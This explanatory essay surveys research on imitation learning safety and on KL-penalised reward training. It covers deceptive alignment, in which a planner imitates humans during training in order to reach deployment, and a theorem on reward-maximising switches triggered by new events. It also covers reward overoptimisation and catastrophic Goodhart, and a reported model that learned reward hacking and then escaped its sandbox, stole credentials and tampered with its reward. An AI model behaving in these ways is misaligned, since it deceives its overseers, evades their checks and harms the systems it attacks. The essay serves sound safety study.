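An imitator's errors can be consistent or random, and fit error does not distinguish between the two. An imitator that always aims two degrees too far left has tested that alternative thoroughly by the end of the game, while one that makes a random move once in 50 moves does not test any alternative for long. A network that is too small is likely to produce consistent errors. The minimum entropy that Zheng and colleagues imposed on their agent produces something closer to random ones.

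The kart and Mario experiments favour the commenter's view. The linear kart controller always responded to the same picture in the same way, so its errors were consistent, yet it still fell off the track several times a lap. The Mario controller got stuck against an obstacle. However, these experiments measured failures, not new strategies, and the plain imitators had no way to learn from a lucky error. An agent in an online phase can repeat a mistake that happens to raise its score, so even a small proportion of useful mistakes might matter. The evidence suggests that poor imitation is an inefficient way to find them, because most of the extra variety consists of failures.

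In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Marks acknowledged that imitators might behave unexpectedly in new situations, but described two results as weak evidence that they will at least be predictable and safe when they are not competent. The image generator DALL-E 2 still produced normal-looking pictures when given gibberish, and the language model GPT-3 continued nonsense with normal-looking text. In a physical task, though, normal behaviour can be the wrong response. For example, a kart will fall off the track if it steers at the edge as if it were in the middle.

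### Harm in the data

Better imitation does not remove harmful behaviour that is in the data. The vase argument holds only if people never knock over vases, but people do lie, threaten and cheat, and a faithful imitator will do so as often as they do. If one message in 10,000 in the data contains a threat, a perfect imitator that writes a million messages a day will write about 100 threats a day. A poor imitator might write more or fewer, and improving its fit would bring it closer to the human rate, not to zero.

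The average rate can also be misleading, because people behave differently in different circumstances. Suppose people conceal a mistake in 1% of their work reports overall, but in 30% of reports where admitting it would get them fired. An exact imitator reproduces both rates. If an operator tells it that it will be replaced if a project fails, the most relevant human examples are those with the 30% rate.

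A language model's training data also include things that people only imagined. When a model writes as an AI system, it can draw on novels, films and online speculation about AI, and in many of these the AI turns against people. In Gwern Branwen's 2022 short story *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World*, an AI system comes to treat its own recent actions as the opening of a story about a superintelligence, and continues the story in the way such stories usually go.

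Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind consider this unlikely. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), they argue that an imitator has no reason to infer that it is in such a story unless someone sets one up, because its data are better explained as the work of people on Earth. Even then, they add, it would only write what a human author would write. Human authors can describe a character taking over an imaginary world, but they do not know how to take over the real one, so their stories contain no working plan.

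This reply is convincing about world takeover but not about lesser harms, which an imitator can cause by copying people, without any superhuman ability. For example, a blackmail letter that a novelist writes for a character could frighten a real person, and a lie told in a story could deceive someone outside it.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether writing about AI affects how language models behave. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying how much of the text discussed AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding documents about misbehaving AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. These differences shrank but did not disappear after the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This is good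 evidence that portrayals of AI are one cause of misconduct. The experiment did not measure how much misconduct also comes from records of ordinary human dishonesty, and a model's choices in test scenarios may differ from what it does at work.

These results suggest that developers can reduce this kind of harm by changing the data. Removing threats, or adding examples of good conduct, in effect gives the imitator a better demonstrator. Fitting the data closely then helps again, because it keeps the imitator near the behaviour the developer selected.

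### Goals inside the imitator

The third danger is that an imitator might pursue goals that none of its demonstrators had. People plan, so a program that predicts them well may itself have to do something like planning. Safety researchers use the term "mesa-optimiser" for a trained model that searches for ways to achieve a goal of its own. Marks listed this among the problems that generative modelling does not address.

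Cohen and Hutter concentrate on the worst outcome, human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let humanity die out if they had it. An imitator that did both would be very easy to tell apart from a human. Training pushes the imitator to be indistinguishable from people, so an advanced imitator should be very unlikely to do this. Cohen and Hutter think anyone who claims otherwise must show very carefully where the training goes wrong.

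A commenter on Cohen and Hutter's paper agreed with its conclusion but not with this reasoning. The commenter argued that nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to, and that history doesn't show what people do with that much power. Some, the commenter said, would surely use it to dominate everyone else. The commenter thought imitators were likely to be safe because they would not be powerful enough to do this, but didn't think their weakness was a good thing to rely on in the long run. Another commenter replied that most people stop wanting more resources well before they could control humanity, that people gain power gradually, and that many separate imitators would keep each other in check.

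This disagreement depends on what the imitator copies. If it copies what people do, it also copies their slowness, limited knowledge and failures, and Cohen and Hutter's argument holds whether people are kind or merely weak. If it copies people's motives but can do far more than they can, the historical record is little help in predicting what it will do. An imitator that runs as thousands of fast copies is in a situation no demonstrator has been in, even if each copy imitates accurately.

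Most of the arguments that Cohen and Hutter reject involve a process inside the imitator taking control of its behaviour. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that good prediction requires choosing what to think about, and that whatever makes those choices might seek more resources in order to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a process has only ever affected the computation it is part of, so the simplest model of its actions leaves out the outside world. In 2016, Paul Christiano suggested that a predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that aliens are broadcasting its data and will insert a few well-timed mistakes to gain influence. Cohen and Hutter reply that the same hypothesis is simpler without the aliens. In 2023, Yudkowsky argued that anything able to simulate a human planner must be able to plan. They agree but point out that working out a plan is different from carrying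 it out.

### A planner without human limits

David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) starts from the idea that a flexible model biased toward simple explanations will learn an approximation of the planning behind people's decisions. People plan only so far ahead and want only so much, but the model's approximation might lack these limits. The model would then plan in a way that no human does, and might seek power as a means to its goals.

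The worry is plausible because limits have to be described in addition to the goal. "Achieve X" is a shorter instruction than "achieve X as a tired person would, and stop at five o'clock". Marks considered a milder case, in which an imitator that plans three actions ahead in a human-like model of the world starts to plan four. Marks expected that this would not look very strange, but a planner with no limit would be a much larger change.

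Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator has to explain all of its data, and that human behaviour is obviously not optimal. Even people who spend hours agonising over the wording of a paper do not first take over the world to make sure of the result. An imitator capable of taking over the world should also be able to detect this difference between human and optimal behaviour.

A made-up example shows how strong this reply is. Suppose that leaving out the human limits shortens the description by 20 bits. A learner that favours simplicity then starts with odds of 2^20 to one, or about a million to one, in favour of the unlimited planner. If the unlimited planner gives each recorded decision half the probability that a human-like planner gives it, every decision halves those odds. The odds are even after 20 decisions, and after 40 they favour the human-like planner by about a million to one.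 A large dataset contains far more than 40 decisions.

The calculation only counts decisions where the two planners would act differently. An unlimited planner with no means of seizing power might go to work and answer its email like anyone else. If it differed from people only when it had an opportunity that nobody in the data had, the data could not rule it out. Cohen and Hutter can answer that unlimited ambition would show much earlier, in how hard someone works and how much they save. This seems right for most goals, but it depends on what the data contain, and nobody has tested it by experiment.

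Krueger has also questioned whether neural networks learn in such an orderly way. A network might suddenly learn planning as a general explanation of its data, and only later add the heuristics and restrictions that make the planning human. There would be a dangerous period in between, when the imitator could plan but did not yet plan like a human. For an imitator that learns only from recordings, this period falls within training, when it takes no actions in the world. The period would still matter if developers stopped training too soon, or if the planner could somehow prevent the later corrections.

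*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* lists reasons to doubt its own argument, including that small mistakes in imitating a person may be harmless and that designers could choose models that are unlikely to plan. In the comments, another researcher argued that an imitator would be safe if it were indistinguishable from a person who accepts correction. Krueger replied that imitation this good was unrealistic for the systems people might build in the coming decades. Both positions imply that the danger shrinks as the imitation improves.

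### A planner that imitates in order to survive

Deceptive alignment is a harder case because a good fit to human behaviour is part of the deception. The idea comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. With imitation, training could produce a network containing a planner with its own goal. The planner would work out that it is inside a program, that training will alter it whenever its output differs from what a person would do, and that its outputs will later affect the world. It would therefore imitate people perfectly during training to reach deployment with its goal intact, and then act on that goal.

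Such a network predicts the training data as well as an honest imitator does, so training does not correct it. Cohen and Hutter's main argument relies on training to remove anything unlike a human, so it does not apply in this case.

They first object that the 2019 paper is about reinforcement learning, where an agent can learn about the consequences of its actions, and that the paper claims only that deceptive alignment might happen. They then argue that an imitator is unlikely to form the beliefs that the planner needs. Training favours whatever helps to predict the next human action, and nothing in this task requires a planner to care about, or even represent, a world that continues after the current prediction. The planner has also never observed its outputs affect anything outside the network.

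This is a good reason to think training does not reward such beliefs, but a weaker reason to think a large language model could not form them. Its training data include machine learning textbooks and many accounts of how developers train and deploy language models. The model has to represent these facts to predict the text, although it need not apply them to itself.

Cohen and Hutter's other argument is about what training does to a planner that already exists. Some part of the network must predict what a person would do. During training, the planner's only job is to approve that prediction, which they remark a rock could do. The planner's parameters would be more useful for improving the prediction, so training should gradually repurpose them. The planner can't prevent this, because it can only approve the human answer or not, which gives it almost no control over the many small adjustments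 that training makes to its parameters.

Cohen and Hutter say that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. If the same parameters both predict people and run the planner, training cannot simply repurpose the ones that run the planner. They still expect the planner to degrade, much as a network that identifies both pictures and music would lose its ability to identify music if its training continued on pictures alone. Whether the planner would degrade enough before deployment is an empirical question. Hubinger and four co-authors wrote in 2023 that predictive models present the easiest version of this problem they know of, so the two groups disagree less about imitators than about AI in general.

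Cohen and Hutter consider agents trained by reinforcement learning to be as competent as possible over the long term a serious extinction risk, and do not extend their conclusion to such agents. An imitator that must keep learning as it works, as people do, needs some process to update it, and their argument covers the updated agent only if that process is still imitation.

If a deceptive planner did survive training, improving its imitation with more human data would not help. It would learn more precisely how to behave while developers could still change it, and its measured distance from people could fall to zero in every situation the developers tested.

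## How a small measured distance can hide bad behaviour

A deceptive planner could keep its measured distance from people at zero until it had a reason to behave differently. Reward training can also make a small measured distance misleading, even when the imitator is honest and has no goals of its own. A KL penalty discourages the trained policy from moving away from the imitator. Developers hope that it also keeps the policy close to the people the imitator copies, but nothing guarantees this.

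With everyday distances there would be a guarantee. If two towns are each 5 km from a third, they are at most 10 km from each other. Mathematicians call this rule the triangle inequality, and KL divergence does not obey it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, prove this with a coin. Suppose a trusted person always plays tails, and the imitator plays heads one time in 200. Then

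KL(person‖imitator) = ln(1/0.995) ≈ 0.005 nats

Suppose reward training leaves the imitator unchanged. The trained policy is then zero nats from the imitator, but its divergence from the person is infinite, because it sometimes plays heads and the person never does. The two small divergences are measured in different directions, since imitation training uses KL(person ‖ imitator) and the KL penalty uses KL(trained policy ‖ imitator).

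An agent that plays heads one time in 200 may do little harm. The danger is that reward training searches for whatever scores well, and will sometimes find behaviour that no human would show but to which the imitator still assigns some probability.

### A switch that the data cannot rule out

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues shows how much behaviour of this kind a very careful imitator must leave possible. Two of them, Cohen and Hutter, had argued that pure imitators are probably safe, but the theorem concerns an agent trained towards reward with such an imitator as its anchor.

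The imitator in the theorem is Bayesian. It holds many hypotheses about how the demonstrator chooses actions, gives more weight to those that fit the data, and averages their predictions by weight. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could generate behaviour, and a program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^−n, so simpler programs start with more weight. This method, Solomonoff induction, is an idealised version of Occam's razor that no computer can run exactly.

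Any program that predicts people well can be given an extra instruction to stop imitating and maximise reward from the moment event E first happens. If this instruction makes the program Δ bits longer, the modified program's starting weight is 2^−Δ times that of the original. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions about every recorded action, so the data cannot change their relative weight. The same instruction can be added to every program, so when E first happens, the modified programs hold at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight.

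Let P be the reward-maximising policy that these programs switch to, and B the imitator. For any sequence of actions after E,

B(actions) ≥ 2^−Δ · P(actions)

The ratio P/B never exceeds 2^Δ, so the KL divergence over the whole future satisfies

KL(P‖B) ≤ Δ · ln 2

(The 2024 version of the paper prints the theorem with a division by log 2, but its proof gives this product.)

If Δ is 30 bits, the switch starts with a weight of about one in a billion, and using it adds at most 20.8 nats to the agent's total distance from the imitator. The agent can then maximise reward for a million steps at an average of about 0.00002 nats per step. The total stays within this limit because the imitator updates on the agent's actions. Once the agent has behaved like a reward maximiser for a while, the programs with the switch explain its recent actions best, and the imitator predicts more of the same. The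 agent can also follow the imitator exactly until something unprecedented happens, and then use all the distance it is allowed.

The length Δ is the sum of four terms.

| Term | What it measures | Why it may be small |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The shortest program that computes the reward | "Add up the rewards received" is a short instruction |
| Event | The shortest program that recognises E | Many new events are easy to describe |
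| Stopping point | The shortest program for a number that tells the search when it has found a good enough policy | The target can move slightly to make this number simple |
| Constant | Code for searching ahead, updating beliefs and a few "if" statements | It is the same for every event, reward and length of time |

The stopping point is the hardest to interpret. It is the target reward that the policy must beat, multiplied by the probability that the agent's predictive model assigned to everything that has happened so far. The target can be set arbitrarily close to the maximum, though a closer target may need a longer description.

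The bound does not depend on the demonstrator's character. It is still Δ · ln 2 even if the people in the data would certainly never do what the reward maximiser does.

The theorem is about reward, so to draw conclusions about harm, Cohen and colleagues assume that the reward is imperfect and that an agent can only secure near-maximal reward permanently by doing something unsafe, such as taking control of the process that issues it. If so, a developer who relies on a KL limit has to set it below the KL divergence needed to switch to the unsafe behaviour.

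The required divergence could be fairly high in practice. A hundred characters of ordinary computer code take up 800 bits, or about 555 nats, so the theorem does not show that an agent limited to 20 nats could carry out a sophisticated takeover. But developers often think about divergence per step, and a limit of 0.01 nats per step allows a total of 555 nats over 55,500 steps.

### Why more data helps so little

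More human data should bring the imitator closer to people, but may not let a developer relax the limit by much. In the theorem, more data help only by ruling out simple events as triggers. Once an event appears in the recordings, it is no longer unprecedented, so the agent needs a trigger that takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with the simplest new thing in your second month of life. Last month's event takes longer to describe, but not enormously longer.

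The length of the shortest description of any event still to come provably grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. For example, it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of the amount of experience. The proof uses the fact that reaching step number T is a new event, and that some gigantic numbers have very short descriptions. "Ten to the power of a trillion" takes only seven words, so however much has already happened, there is always a future step that is easy to describe.

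No real agent will run for that many steps, so the proof overstates the practical problem, but new events that are simple to describe are still common in practice. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, whose developers still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite having enormous datasets.

A commenter on the paper by Cohen and colleagues doubted that imitation is at a special disadvantage, arguing that an agent that can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. Another commenter replied that reward generalises further, because someone can recognise that malaria has gone, or that a chess game is won, even if the steps that led there were unlike anything a person would do. The reply fits the theorem, in which a short program specifies the reward in every situation. The first commenter's objection is stronger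 for real networks, which may extrapolate human behaviour more confidently than an ideal Bayesian would.

Replacing KL divergence with another distance can make the problem worse. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. A limit of 1% on this distance would let an agent cause a disaster 1% of the time even if the base policy never did, whereas any finite KL limit rules out outcomes that have zero probability under the base policy. A quantilizer that selects among whole plans does better than a limit on either distance, because it caps how much more likely the switch to bad behaviour can become. Cohen and colleagues keep the KL limit but propose an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure.

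### A teacher that says nothing

The theorem describes a learner that nobody can build, so Cohen and colleagues tested parts of the argument on an open language model, Mixtral-8x7B, using the version trained only to predict text. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received each score as its reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens, or word-pieces.

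Mixtral was also the model from which the teacher's divergence was measured. Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual KL penalty, but the agent either learned nothing or found a high-reward strategy and pursued it regardless of the penalty. They then built a network whose total divergence from Mixtral could not exceed a fixed limit in each conversation. They trained three agents with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

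The agents allowed a distance of 20 nats from Mixtral learned to say nothing as the teacher. When the teacher's line was empty, the student's reply was often empty too, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Short exchanges also fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into 256 tokens. The agents switched from double to single line spacing to save room. Most of the measured distance came from the first few turns. After several empty lines, Mixtral gave a high probability to another one, so staying silent added almost nothing to the distance.

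The agents limited to a distance of 10 nats could not change the spacing or guarantee silence within that limit, but they used almost all of it moving in that direction.

Cohen and colleagues use a calculation to argue that this was not human behaviour. A quantilizer that kept only one in about 22,000 conversations from a collection would be 10 nats from that collection. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from real human text but within 10 nats of the imitator.

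They also doubled the length of the conversation without changing the total budget, which halved the divergence available per token. Empty lines were about as common as before with a budget of 10 nats and more common with 20, although one might expect the lower divergence per token to make the agent look more human.

Finally, they asked another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to compare pairs of transcripts.

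| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

The experiment tested only one task with one model, and the harm it showed, a rude teacher, was mild. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not confirm the link between near-maximal reward and simplicity, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high score. The experiment does support the more practical part of their argument, that an agent can start a simple, unhuman pattern with a single increase in measured distance and then continue it with little further increase.

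A commenter compared the result to adversarial images, in which a change too small for a person to notice makes a classifier give the wrong answer. They suggested checking behaviour at several scales, so that each word and a summary of the whole conversation both have to look normal. A summary would probably expose the silent teacher, but the commenter did not test the idea.

### True and measured reward

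The silent teacher is an extreme case of overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements of this effect, made on models of the GPT-3 generation. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so a large reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. Gao and colleagues used it to label the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models to predict those labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the small reward models and tracked how the large one scored the language model's answers.

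As the KL divergence from the starting policy grew, the true score, from the large model, rose and then fell. The measured score, from the small model, ended up well above it. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the true score:

R = d · (α − β · d) when a program picks the best of n answers

R = d · (α − β · ln d) when the model learns by reinforcement learning

α reflects how much the first steps help, and β how quickly errors in the measured reward outweigh that help. In the first formula, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that value. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, the whole gain is lost when the KL divergence reaches four times its best value. Gao and colleagues worked out this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000 answers, or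 about 10 nats.

The second formula peaks at a different point, and reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than picking the best of several answers to achieve a similar improvement. So no single number of nats is safe for every method. Gao and colleagues note that some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the second formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

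How far a policy can safely move also depends on how much preference data the reward model has seen. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse a simple case where the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that a policy within K nats of a base policy that knows nothing about the rewards can gain at most

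σ · √(2K)

on average. Two nats can buy up to two standard deviations, and it takes eight nats to buy four. A second limit has the same form, but with roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons in place of K. Beyond the point where the two limits meet, extra divergence can't bring more true reward and risks exploiting errors. By this rule, ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats.

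To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained smaller models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The best achievable true reward grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the smallest model without noise, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, while linear growth explained 57.1%. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. This slow growth means that a developer cannot relax the KL limit much by collecting more data. Cohen and colleagues' theorem has the same implication, but for a different reason and a different kind of data.

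### Rare jackpots

The square-root limit depends on very high rewards being extremely rare, as they are under a bell curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens when such rewards are less rare. They treat measured reward as true value plus an error, and ask how often the error is very large. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

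For example, suppose the probability that the error exceeds t is 1/t². An error above a million then has a probability of one in a trillion. An agent that raises this to one in 100,000 increases its average measured reward by about 10, since 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 10. Its KL divergence from the base policy is

0.00001 · ln(10,000,000) − 0.00001 ≈ 0.00015 nats

Under a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average by no more than 0.017. The agent can increase the reward further, while shrinking the divergence towards zero, by aiming for even larger errors less often. It behaves exactly like the base policy in all but a tiny fraction of cases, so its true value is no better. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

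The paper also proves that if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true value, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true value without limit.

Kwa and colleagues tested real reward models, and these looked light-tailed. They sampled tens of thousands of texts and found reward distributions close to a bell curve, with one ambiguous case when the texts were random tokens. They also searched for texts that a reward model would score unusually highly. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the base policy and would gain only about 0.02 in reward. They still warn that future rewards might have heavier tails, and that errors in practice are probably not independent of true value.

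Limiting the range of the reward prevents this failure, because no single output can then be worth a million. It doesn't prevent the failure in the Mixtral experiment, where no reply could score above 1. That agent gained a modest amount in nearly every turn, rather than a huge amount very rarely.

### Reward hacking in current training

Many language models now learn from rewards given by programs that check, for example, whether a mathematical answer is correct or software passes its tests. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain why these rewards can fail too. A program that checks only the final answer gives the same reward to a sound derivation and a lucky guess with invented reasoning. An agent that can edit files may be able to change the tests.

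Researchers at Anthropic deliberately let this happen on a large scale in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026). They trained a model of the same class as the company's Opus models on 80 environments from the company's real training that they knew were hackable, to approximate a training run in which nobody had worked to prevent reward hacking.

The model learned to cheat, and this led to more serious misbehaviour. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack in the same tests. The trained model would also tamper with its own reward, and it gave advice on making biological weapons when a grader, the program or model that scores its answers, would reward this.

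When there was no clear grader, or no reward for misbehaving, the model appeared well aligned. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. One of them commented that it was very hard to tell from ordinary behavioural tests that anything was wrong. They did not publish the model's KL divergence alongside these findings, but the pattern resembles the switch in Cohen and colleagues' theorem. An average over ordinary conversations would include few of the situations where the model behaved badly.

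In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for this disposition directly. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, graders rewarded a certain style of Python code while another authority, such as the user, preferred the opposite style. The other set reversed these preferences. If the two copies wrote different code, each in the style its documents said graders rewarded, the model gave more weight to the grader's preference than to the other authority's.

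Højmark and colleagues applied the test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader generally increased over the run, while its preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. In a late version, the model's honesty also depended heavily on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty. The researchers distinguish this reward-seeking from reward hacking, because a model can learn one specific cheat without reasoning about graders, and a reward-seeker may behave well as long as good behaviour is rewarded. Both appeared in a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack. On one coding feature, its gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

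In September 2026, after its models had broken into real systems during tests, Anthropic said that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance. Its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

### Limiting the direction of change

If a small change can do more harm than a large one, it may help to control the kind of change training makes. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried this on the model's parameters in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. Reinforcement learning changes very many parameters, but a few main directions account for much of the effect. In a run without reward hacking, the leading direction stayed similar between steps 20 and 80, with an average similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical). In a run with hacking, the average was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers the similarity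 fell below 0.1.

The method first trains the model briefly on clean examples and records the main directions in which its parameters move. During reinforcement learning, it keeps only the part of each update that lies along those directions. The test used a 3-billion-parameter model solving mathematics problems, with a loophole in the prompt that let it score without solving them.

| Method | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
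|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Every run also used a KL penalty with a small coefficient of 0.001. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model still exploited the loophole within about 50 steps, though a stronger penalty might have worked better. With five or ten trusted directions, the model went about 200 steps without exploiting it, so the method delayed hacking but may not have prevented it. Deng and colleagues describe the study as preliminary. The method also needs examples known to be clean, which are harder to find for tasks that people cannot yet do well.

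### Where the KL penalty survives

By 2025, some strong language models trained by reinforcement learning were no longer KL-regularised to a predictive base policy. Cohen and colleagues wrote in the 2025 conference version of their paper that all cutting-edge ones were, but *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, had already introduced an open method for training models to reason at length without the KL penalty. The stated reason for dropping it was that such models move far from their starting point anyway, so holding them near it is unnecessary. The method rewards correct final answers directly to avoid the errors of a learned reward model.

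*DAPO* still limits how much each update can change the policy, but it measures the change from the policy just before the update, not from the original model. It gives the example of an action with a probability of 1%, which one update can raise to about 1.2% with the usual setting. *DAPO* allows about 1.28%. If the probability rose by 28% every time, it would be about 50 times as high after 16 updates. The limit therefore slows the deliberate departure from the original model but doesn't cap it.

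Other developers have adopted the method. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) describes a released model trained with a modified version of DAPO. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) says that removing the penalty encourages exploration but may lead the model to produce incoherent or irrelevant output.

The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says that training with a reward model of human preferences typically includes the penalty, because the policy may otherwise exploit the reward model's errors. The penalty is often based on the policy's distance from a model trained on human demonstrations.

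Some recent training falls between the two. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) penalises divergence from the original model only at tokens where the reward does not favour a change. It also trains the model to keep imitating the original's answers to general questions. The program measures the divergence on 170 reference examples during training, but does not stop the run if the divergence exceeds the threshold.

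These open systems show that a KL penalty is now optional in reasoning training, although the largest companies do not always publish such details and their practice may differ. Without the penalty, a developer can still measure how far the model has moved, but only the accuracy of the reward and any other safeguards discourage it from moving somewhere harmful.

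## Why closeness makes new strategies rare

Staying close to human behaviour makes good new ideas rare as well as disasters. If a strategy has probability p under the base policy, an agent that samples from that policy needs 1/p attempts on average before the strategy appears. The chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A strategy with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each attempt has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a million attempts and a 95% chance in three million. When the strategy is a correct answer, researchers average this chance over many problems and call the result pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

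### Picking the best of many attempts

The simplest way to use many attempts is best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs from the base policy. The resulting policy moves away from the base policy only slowly as n grows.

To see how slowly, suppose that every output has its own score and a tiny probability. Place the outputs on a scale u from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), so that a random output is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n lands at or below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Its density at u is therefore n · uⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for the base policy. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, and the average of ln u for the best of n is −1/n, so

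KL(best-of-n‖base) = ln n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Many papers treated this formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However many samples the program draws, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), while the formula gives 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples. The formula is accurate when the same output is unlikely to turn up twice, as with long texts.

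Beirami and colleagues also proved that the best of n samples beats a single new sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time, because the new sample makes n + 1 in total and each is equally likely to be the best. The last column of the table gives the average improvement when scores follow a bell curve.

| Samples | Highest possible KL divergence (nats) | Highest chance of beating one new sample | Average gain (standard deviations) |
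|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 90.9% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 99.0% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 99.9% | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 99.99% | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 99.9999% | 4.9 |

Choosing the best of a thousand samples gains 3.2 standard deviations, and drawing another 999,000 gains only 1.6 more. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises this as a practical objection to safety methods that rely on sampling. Each doubling of the number of samples adds only one bit of selection, so a developer would probably do better using the computing power to train a bigger model for longer.

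Best-of-n can select an output only if it appears among the n samples, so it makes any output at most n times as likely as under the base policy. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same limit. With 1,000 samples, a discovery that has a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy is selected at most once in 1,000 runs on average.

More sophisticated methods face a similar barrier. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, an algorithm must either check the reward of at least an eighth of all possible answers or draw samples from the base model, and that it needs more samples the worse the model covers the good answers.

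### Ten steps, with and without feedback

Beirami and colleagues also analyse a method that chooses the best of several continuations for each block of text before going on to the next. It generally needs only a tenth as many samples as choosing among complete texts to achieve a similar balance between reward and divergence.

The reduction in attempts can be much larger. If a plan has ten steps and the base policy gets each one right with probability 0.3, the whole plan has probability 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.000006, and appears about once in 170,000 attempts. If the agent instead learns immediately whether each step is right, and repeats the step until it is, each step takes an average of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, tries, and all ten take about 33.

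Both searches find the same plan, but they take different amounts of work. A policy that always follows the plan is 10 · ln(1/0.3), or about 12 nats, from the base policy, whichever search found it.

| Probability of each correct step | Distance of the finished plan (nats) | Attempts at the whole plan, with feedback only at the end | Tries at single steps, with feedback on each |
|---|---|---|---|
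| 0.5 | 6.9 | 1,024 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 170,000 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 23 | 10 billion | 100 |
| 0.01 | 46 | 100 billion billion | 1,000 |

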